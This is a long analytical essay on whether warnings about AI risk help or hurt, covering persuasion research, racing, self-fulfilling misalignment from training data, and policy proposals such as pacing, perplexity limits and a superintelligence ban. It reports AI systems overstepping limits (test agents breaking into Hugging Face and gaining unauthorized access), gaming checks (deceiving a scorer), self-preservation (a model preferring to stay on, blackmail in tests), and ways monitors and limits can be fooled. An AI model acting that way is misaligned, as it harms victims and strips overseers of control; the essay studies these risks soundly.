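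Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms instead of extinction. They think reminders of death make people defensive. This explanation is doubtful, since Tannenbaum and colleagues had 89 samples in which the message mentioned death, and they found no support for any of the three predictions they tested about such messages. A more plausible explanation is that extinction through AI is too abstract. Trippenbach and colleagues do cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success. They say this film was an exception because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

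The test ranks messages but doesn't measure how many people each would persuade to act. That number could be almost zero or in the thousands, whatever the message's rank. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw politics as the answer and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The test also came before the break-ins of summer 2026, which gave campaigners concrete incidents to describe.

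People who work on existential risk may find it hard to guess what moves the public, because the messages that recruited them may work poorly on others. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* reports that most people who had made preventing human extinction their main cause judged it uniquely bad compared with other catastrophes, but ordinary people, when asked without further prompting, did not.

Many people were already worried about AI without a campaign to prompt them. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the US, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, while only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. In various polls, around 60% also said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet people ranked AI well below war, climate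 change and unemployment as a problem.

People can support AI regulation for reasons other than worry. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of European attitudes, found that support for legal rules depended heavily on whether people thought the EU's current efforts were adequate. Among those who saw AI mainly as an opportunity, support depended more on their assessment of the policies than on ideology. These findings come from a survey rather than an experiment, but they suggest that people can welcome AI and still want stricter rules for it.

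### Who can do anything about it?

The findings about health apply only partly to AI, because a smoker who quits becomes safer, while someone who stops using chatbots is no safer from a loss of control at an AI company. Most people can act only through politics, for example by voting, joining a campaign or writing to a representative. For a letter to help, enough other people have to write too, the representative has to respond, parliament has to pass a law, and companies have to follow it. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%, and the letter itself contributes less than that.

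People who doubt that they can do much are not necessarily in denial. Health campaigns can truthfully tell smokers that quitting works, but nobody can promise voters that a particular law will keep AI under control. Campaigns can still truthfully say that public pressure sometimes works. Trippenbach and colleagues point to campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns that pushed an issue onto the political agenda, and argue that elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome when the public pays little attention. This is an argument for collective efficacy, the idea that people can bring about change by acting together, and a campaign could make it in either a frightening or a hopeful tone.

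Unlike most of the public, developers and officials may be able to remove a danger they are warned about. If someone warns the medicine wholesaler's managers that their agent can delete its own log, they can move the log to another server the same afternoon. Witte's model predicts that a specific warning like this should work well on people who can act on it, at least if they believe the warning. But the experiments described here tested members of the public, often from paid online panels. They provide no direct evidence about a chief executive who would lose money by following the advice, or about a minister who fears that another country won't follow it.

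The AI studies show that warnings can raise people's estimates of the risk, but not that people then do anything about it, although people who rely on fear often assume that a more alarmed public will force governments to act. There is even less evidence that hopeful messages lead people to act. Hoes and Gilardi's positive headlines described AI's benefits, which is closer to plain optimism than to constructive hope, and the other AI experiments did not include a hopeful message.

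A better experiment would give one group a warning about loss of control, a second group the same warning with a specific request to contact their representative, and a third group a description of a good future with the same request. A month later, the researchers would count how many people in each group had contacted their representative. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the request adds to the warning's effect, and comparing the last two would show whether the warning or the hopeful description leads more people to act on the request.

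## Can expecting disaster help to bring it about?

When Amodei calls doomerism self-fulfilling, he implies that people who expect a disaster can help to cause it. In a bank run, for example, a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A prediction can also be self-defeating, meaning that it makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when a town raises its levees because of a flood forecast.

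The same warning about AI can both reduce and increase the risk of disaster, because different people respond to it differently. A safety team might test a model for another month, while a defence minister might demand that the country build advanced AI before its rivals do.

A self-defeating forecast can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for people's reactions. Suppose the risk of an accident is 30% if nobody says anything, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers it by half a point:

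actual risk = 30% − ½ × published forecast

Suppose people react to a forecast of a 30% risk of disaster by bringing the risk down to 15%, and to a forecast of 20% by bringing it down only to 20%. The 20% forecast is accurate, but the 30% forecast leaves people safer, even though it makes the forecaster look like an alarmist. Unfortunately, this gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, at least until people notice and stop reacting.

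### The lesson of Y2K

For decades programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the affected programs. The date passed with few serious failures, and many people decided the experts had invented the problem.

We would expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs worked or were unnecessary. To tell which, we have to look at systems that nobody repaired. Engineers who set the clocks forward on such systems saw some of them fail, so the bug was real. But some countries that spent far less on repairs also had few problems, which suggests the gloomier warnings overestimated how far the failures would spread.

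Nobody can test superintelligence in advance, the way a computer can be tested by setting its clock forward, and there won't be an unprotected world to compare ours with. Smaller comparisons are possible, though. OpenAI repeated its July test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software in place, which was roughly like comparing a repaired computer with an unrepaired one.

### Racing out of fear

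Some leading AI companies exist partly because their founders feared what others would build. In 2014 Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). The following year he co-founded OpenAI, partly because he worried about Google's lead. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, where they wanted to put more emphasis on safety.

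They reasoned that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful people should build it. Whether this helps depends on how much the extra competitor makes everyone hurry. Suppose a careless company's system would have a 30% chance of escaping control and a careful company's a 10% chance, and only the first system built matters. If the careful company enters the race and has even odds of winning, the average risk falls from 30% to 20%. But if the competition adds 15 percentage points to the risk of both systems, the average becomes 35%, which is worse than if the careful company had stayed out. In this example, joining reduces the risk only if haste adds less than 10 points.

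Nobody knows the real figures. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed Google and others to bring out their own chatbots faster. Anthropic has become another strong competitor, but it has also published much of the best evidence about how its own models misbehave.

Fear between countries can produce a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that an American attempt to win the race outright has three dangers: China might win instead, the shift in power might start a war, or either country might lose control of what it builds. They note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence. In their view, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence,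 so an American push could start the race that the United States fears.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has made this argument for years. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), he and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of a race is risky even if nobody is racing, because people start to treat ethical considerations as obstacles. He now calls the story of a US-China race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues in one passage that the strong version of this story comes almost entirely from the West and that the real race is between mostly American companies.

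Many of the people who say the US is in an AI race with China benefit from that story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting it through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that Republican and Democratic politicians now want any regulation to preserve American competitiveness. It also points out that the Chinese government debates policy in private, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules. This is a good reason not to be too confident that China isn't racing.

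The fear in these stories is mostly that a rival will win, and only sometimes that AI will escape everyone's control. People have a strong reason to want to build superintelligence first if they think it will be controllable and decisive, but none if they think whoever builds it will lose control of it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both said a more democratic world depends on democracies getting there before authoritarian states. Warnings about AI may still strengthen the belief that superintelligence will be controllable and decisive, because a listener can accept that the technology is immensely powerful and ignore the warning about losing control.

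Fear of losing control has also led people to ask for restraint. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and call disaster scenarios "highly performative", meaning roughly that the scenarios help shape the world they describe. Their examples include the 2023 call for a six-month pause and a speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction. In 2026 Amodei argued for slowing down, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

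Restraint is hard to achieve. In June, before the break-ins, the historian Niall Ferguson described two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement (Ferguson, 2026). Warnings about AI probably did speed up the race by contributing to the founding of some companies, but the record doesn't support the claim that speeding it up is all they do.

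### Models that learn from stories about AI

Warnings about AI might also affect how AI systems behave. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and later training turns it into an assistant. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who also led the work on the power-seeking theorems, suggested that a model trained on many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people may learn to predict that an AI will deceive, and then do so itself. Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in the post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, published under the name TurnTrout (2025).

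One piece of evidence came from a technique that estimates which training texts most influenced a model's answer. When a model said it would prefer to stay switched on, the technique pointed to a script about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But a commenter noticed that the second most influential text was about an exhausted man facing a snake. A model can learn about self-preservation from almost any story, so removing stories about HAL from the training data might achieve very little.

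Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model far smaller than today's leading ones, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each version learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One version used ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced about 9% of the data to remove most discussion of AI and texts about sinister non-human minds. The other two used ordinary text plus millions of machine-written articles, stories and plot summaries, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of these added texts, AI systems behaved badly, and in the other they considered behaving badly but chose not to.

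The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Some scenarios came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the added texts described similar situations. The others came from a textbook, and none of the added texts matched them.

| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
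|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a far larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect carried over to scenarios that the stories did not cover. The bad stories made no difference to the textbook scenarios. Choosing at random would produce the misaligned action half the time, so a score of 45% shows only a weak tendency to misbehave.

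Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training, using example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good stories. Strangely, the model trained on the bad stories now did better than the ordinary one. Perhaps it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it has already learned to represent. But bad stories added only near the end of the first stage had a lasting effect. In an online summary also called *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers report that further training on harmless material undid some of the improvement.

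These results concern what a small model picks from two written options. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same texts on a model about the size of o4-mini, the company's 2025 reasoning model. On the original scenarios, the good and bad stories moved the answers in the expected directions, but less than they had in the small model. On more realistic conversations, the models trained on either set of stories did at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, all three scored about the same on average. OpenAI left out safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how the stories would interact with it.

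Anthropic's experience offers more support for Turner's hypothesis. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude took the blackmail test described earlier for the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AI behaves in such stories. The company's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which had not prepared the model to act as an agent. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on documents about the company's principles and on stories of admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

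The company went further in public, saying that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil", according to Euronews (2026). The experiments don't quite show this. Kutasov and colleagues added stories about AI behaving well but did not remove those about evil AI to see whether the blackmail stopped, and better examples can improve a model's behaviour whatever caused the problem.

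Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such lessons can be fragile. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented shipping world, in which AI dispatchers assign work by a fair charter rather than price. The largest model was then given 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When just 164 of the examples favoured the cheaper choice over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. Bad lessons from science fiction may be just as easy to override.

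Self-fulfilling misalignment occurs in small models, but it is uncertain whether it occurs in large ones. Turner called it "pretty hypothetical" in an interview for Transformer's article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

Kokotajlo worried that people would use the hypothesis that expecting disaster helps cause it to blame those who warn about AI, and wrote that AI systems won't be aligned just because "we believe hard enough that they will be". At Kokotajlo's request, Turner added a disclaimer saying that developers should change how they train AI, and that pessimists need not stop sharing their opinions. If a few authors stayed silent, it would make no noticeable difference to the trillions of words used to train AI.

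Another commenter, Martin Randall, made the best argument against silence. Text about misaligned AI may be harmless to models, in which case people can publish it freely. If it is harmful, developers need to know that, and they can only find out if somebody discusses it. Writing about the danger would have been a mistake only if everything else on the internet were safe to train on, but the internet already contains stories about dangerous AI, such as *2001*, that can no longer be withdrawn.

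Developers have better options because they choose a model's training data. They can filter out gloomy text and still leave it online for people to read. But a model that knows nothing about how AI can go wrong would be less useful for safety research. Tice and colleagues got better results by adding good examples than by removing bad ones, and would filter only especially harmful material. Detailed accounts of how companies monitor a model's reasoning, for instance, could help the model detect when it is being monitored. Writers who want to help could write more stories in which an AI system faces a real temptation and turns it down.

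### Does despair make people give up?

Someone who is sure of disaster might leave safety research or never start. This matters more for AI than for most causes, because safety research depends on a fairly small number of specialists. Häggström's worry about pessimism over cooperation also applies to individuals. An engineer who thinks somebody will certainly build a dangerous system may decide to build it first, or at least to earn money by working on it.

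Despair could also distort the companies' own judgement. If the most worried people refuse to work there, the remaining staff will be more hopeful on average and will estimate the risk to be lower. However, Mills's report of alarm at Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that many worried people have stayed.

The evidence that belief in doom makes people withdraw is poor. The persuasion experiments, including the 63-country climate study, mostly tested members of the public, who were not doing safety research that they could give up.

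Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo, two of the best-known pessimists, still work to prevent the disaster they expect. But they are a biased sample, because we seldom hear from people who despaired and left the field. To find out how common that is, someone would have to ask several hundred young researchers to estimate the risk, then check a few years later who had left and why.

### When optimism defeats itself

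People who expect success can undermine it by dropping the precautions it depends on. Suppose a company's AI agents have a 10% chance of escaping each year, and monitoring cuts that to 2%. After a safe year, the managers look at the low estimate, decide that the monitoring is an expensive nuisance, and switch it off. The risk goes back to 10%, because the 2% estimate was correct only while the monitoring was on.

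Good test results can lead to the same mistake. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But the model misbehaved far more often in situations unlike the training scenarios than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. In the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues found that the model that had largely abandoned the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as the model that followed it, so someone who judged them only by talking to them would have been equally reassured by both.

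The effect of optimism therefore depends on what people are optimistic about. Confidence that a machine is safe tends to make it less safe, because people check it less. Optimism about other people, however, can be self-fulfilling. If two governments expect each other to respect a limit on AI training, both have a reason to respect it, whereas both will prepare to cheat if they expect cheating.

Telling either government to be more trusting would not help much, and might be dangerous if the other really was cheating. Countries stopped most bank runs by insuring deposits, so that customers no longer had to care what everyone else believed. Reliable inspections could similarly reduce the need for trust in an agreement between AI rivals, by letting each side discover cheating before it had fallen too far behind.

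## How can caution and hope be combined in policy?

Amodei's September 2026 plan begins with inspection. He published it after the July attack on Hugging Face helped convince him that AI companies should slow down. Most of the other proposals published that autumn try to prevent a disaster without giving up everything people hope to gain from AI. They can be compared by what each would prevent, what benefits it would preserve, and what evidence would make it stricter or looser. If a proposal doesn't specify that evidence, a restriction can outlast the danger, and a company can keep promising to be careful no matter how many warnings appear.

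### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei calls this approach pacing. Companies would go on training models, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
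2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

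Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or hacking. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

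This argument fits the earlier calculation, in which a delay is worth only as much as people learn from it. It is persuasive about experiments on models, but less so about everything else. In 2023 governments could have written laws and companies could have secured their computers without a more capable model. Another difficulty is that if the most capable models are always the most instructive, there will always be a reason to build one more before slowing down.

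Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, lists what they would require:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and not just before release.
- Government or licensed testers could block a release, and also training inside the company.
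- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The rules on internal use are the most important addition. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a law about commercial products would not have applied to them.

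The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law. Anthropic has adopted 14 days voluntarily, during which it will use a new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. If researchers carry on with the previous model in the meantime, the next model arrives late by

delay = *w* × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

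Here *w* is the waiting period, and *s* is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If the new model doubles the speed, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days and a 90-day wait delays it by 45. If the new model speeds research up by only 10%, a 90-day wait delays it by about eight days. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI is accelerating AI research most, which is when people most need the time.

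Fourteen days is still very short. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the first known note from one agent to the others and the alert that led staff to begin stopping the tests. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be much more likely to reveal such a problem.

Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

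### Limiting how far AI exceeds people

Amodei's plan is mainly about speed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, focus more on where AI development ends up. They want to keep building smarter AI for science, medicine and national security, but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

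*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the argument for these limits, which is that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". The worry is passive loss of control, in which people can't really oversee an AI's decisions because they can't follow them. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

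Any such limit needs a measure. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

One proposal is for companies to agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reach a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. For example, if a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

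Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though they help competitors. Perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power, because it also reflects improvements from more efficient training methods.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but also pointed out that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica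 also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on the first stage of training would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning and time to find better ways to train models. Relying more on reinforcement learning could make misalignment worse, since faulty rewards are one of its main causes.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company could cheat on a rule that sets a minimum perplexity for models. A model that never produces the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any word that contains it. This makes its perplexity on ordinary text infinite, so it would satisfy any minimum, however capable it was. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

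Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then catch up very quickly once somebody relaxed or broke the limit. They still support the proposal because it would provide more time and companies could improve the standard later, but they would like to limit research on training methods as well. Their most serious concern is that today's models may already predict text well enough for later training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, in which case a limit on perplexity would come too late.

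Perplexity also doesn't measure AI's abilities against people's. Language models were better than people at predicting the next word while still far worse at most jobs, so someone would have to decide which score meant that AI was too far beyond human ability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures more directly related to the danger: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A rule could, for example, become stricter whenever AI's share of the research rose and oversight did not improve.

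### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a much stricter law. Their bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

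*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, but several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present course, which, if true, would make a ban easy to justify.

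The definition is still a problem. It covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Today's leading models arguably can do this already, so the ban could forbid much of the AI that the new agency is supposed to review and approve. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This criterion fits the danger better, but nobody could safely test for it by letting a system try.

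Under the pause, the agency could approve systems that passed its reviews, so the policy could adjust to new evidence, at least in principle. The ban has no such provision and would stay in force until Congress repealed it, even if researchers solved alignment. A defender of the ban can answer that Congress can repeal a law but can't reverse a takeover. This is a strong answer, though a compulsory review every five years would keep most of the protection and make a mistake easier to correct.

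Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The bill's sponsors would use international agreements and export controls to prevent that. Amodei's third step also depends on verifying what China does, so both plans share this weakness. However, a country that slowed down would lose its lead more gradually than one that stopped.

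### Building AI that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, who leads work on the International AI Safety Report, proposes building a different kind of AI, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that might account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would not choose actions to please anyone. Researchers could use it to find drug candidates or plan experiments, much as in the Tool AI scenario of *AI Pathways*.

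The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents. Suppose the medicine wholesaler's agent tries to close 40 shortage reports. The Scientist AI estimates the chance that this would hide a real shortage, and ordinary software blocks the action if the chance is above 1%. The managers would have to set the threshold carefully, because an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a 0.01% chance of doing harm, would do harm about once a day on average without reaching the 1% threshold. A capable agent might also split a harmful plan into steps that each looked harmless.

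The other difficulty is that people can turn a system that answers questions into an agent. They only have to ask it repeatedly which action would best achieve a goal, and connect its answers to software that carries them out. Companies would still have commercial reasons to build agents even if Bengio's design removed the system's own reasons to resist people.

If a system without goals could do most of the valuable research, society would lose much less by restricting AI agents. The best evidence of success would be that the system's probability estimates stayed accurate in unfamiliar situations, including when an agent was trying to fool it.

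The table compares the four approaches. Some entries about evidence are inferences from a proposal's aims, because not every proposal includes this information.

| Proposal | Main danger | Good it tries to preserve | Reason to tighten | Reason to relax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing plan | Capabilities outrun safety work | Medical and economic benefits; the democracies' lead | New incidents, or capabilities that rise without matching safeguards | Evaluators confirm that the safeguards work |
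| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI far beyond human understanding | Human control, with continued progress | Monitoring falls behind | Better safety methods; more capable people |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Anyone builds superintelligence | Advanced AI that passes federal review | The agency finds dangerous capabilities | For the pause, approved rules; for the ban, none |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Agents with harmful goals | Scientific research and advice | Agents learn to fool it | Its probabilities stay accurate under attack |

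### Deciding in advance what a warning means

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies to AI a method used by intelligence agencies, which list the signs of an attack in advance and then watch for them. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and a gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Each indicator is a sign that might appear, and the institute calls a documented case of one an indication.

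At Level 1 of its scale, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 covers a consistent pattern of real incidents. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, attempts to correct the systems no longer work.

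The July attack on Hugging Face could count as an isolated incident, which would put it at Level 2. But the agents also tried to deceive a scorer, gained unauthorized access, and did some harm, which matches part of the description of Level 4. People could reasonably disagree about the level, and a company with a product to launch would have an incentive to choose the lower one. The scale would be more useful if each level had precise criteria and required a particular response, such as a 90-day ban on using new models for AI research once incidents reached Level 3.

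Governments also need a plan for what to do if control has already been lost. The most severe measures Gruetzemacher describes, such as cutting off power and production, would do terrible harm to people. Officials would hesitate to order them, and the delay might be fatal. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends investing in food and medicine supplies and backup power, so that a shutdown would do less harm and officials would be more willing to order one in time. Engineers could also install physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, which might make it possible to reverse a loss of control, though only with extreme damage.

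Much of this work is worth doing even if AI never escapes control, because food stockpiles and backup power also help in floods and wars. People who disagree about how likely an AI disaster is can therefore support it.

### Why should companies set their own pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but objects to letting AI companies shape their own regulation. Amodei models the embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, who have influence because governments require banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who are there at a company's invitation have no such power. If they earn far less than the company's staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the company's backers pay them equally well, they will hardly be independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron,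 the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

Amodei addresses part of this in the November essay, where he now wants a law that would let outside testers block training and releases. But companies can still influence what the public learns from evaluators. Anthropic, for example, chose what to redact from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that the company had made redactions. That is a real safeguard, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A government could improve on this by collecting a fee from the companies, paying the evaluators itself, and giving its own officials the full report.

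### Does the debate distract from accountability?

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that people who see AI as humanity's saviour and people who see it as an existential threat both make the mistake of treating superintelligence as inevitable. The public then discusses how to align superintelligence, they say, when it should be asking which AI systems it wants and who answers for the damage they do. Müller and Spielkamp also object to calculations in which a small chance of extinction outweighs any violation of rights today. They say these calculations suit AI companies because worrying about a distant catastrophe requires little of them.

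The last point was stronger before the summer of 2026. The break-ins had identifiable victims, and people can hold specific companies responsible. Making those companies liable would hold them accountable and give them a reason to prevent a worse loss of control. The case for pacing doesn't depend on counting future generations either, since a catastrophe would kill or disempower people alive now.

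Müller and Spielkamp themselves describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy until countries could no longer cooperate against existential threats. If they are right, accountable institutions are part of prevention. Their criticism also exposes a gap in the pacing plan, because none of Amodei's five principles concerns compensation for people AI harms.

### Can a middle position excuse racing?

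A company that favours both caution and progress can advertise its caution without slowing down. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya went further, saying the September essay made a case for concentrating power with Anthropic.

Amodei replies that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up everyone else. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

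OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is some evidence that good practices spread. Anthropic's promise to stop is much weaker, because Amodei doesn't say what evidence would lead the company to do so. A six-week delay is a real sacrifice when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic chose its length and can decide when it ends. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the new measures to cost it much.

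Stricter positions don't necessarily stop the race either. A modest waiting period that became law would restrain every company more than a ban that Congress never passes. Supporters of pacing could better answer the charge of making excuses if they published in advance which test results would make them stop training, and let someone with no financial interest in the company decide whether a model had produced those results.
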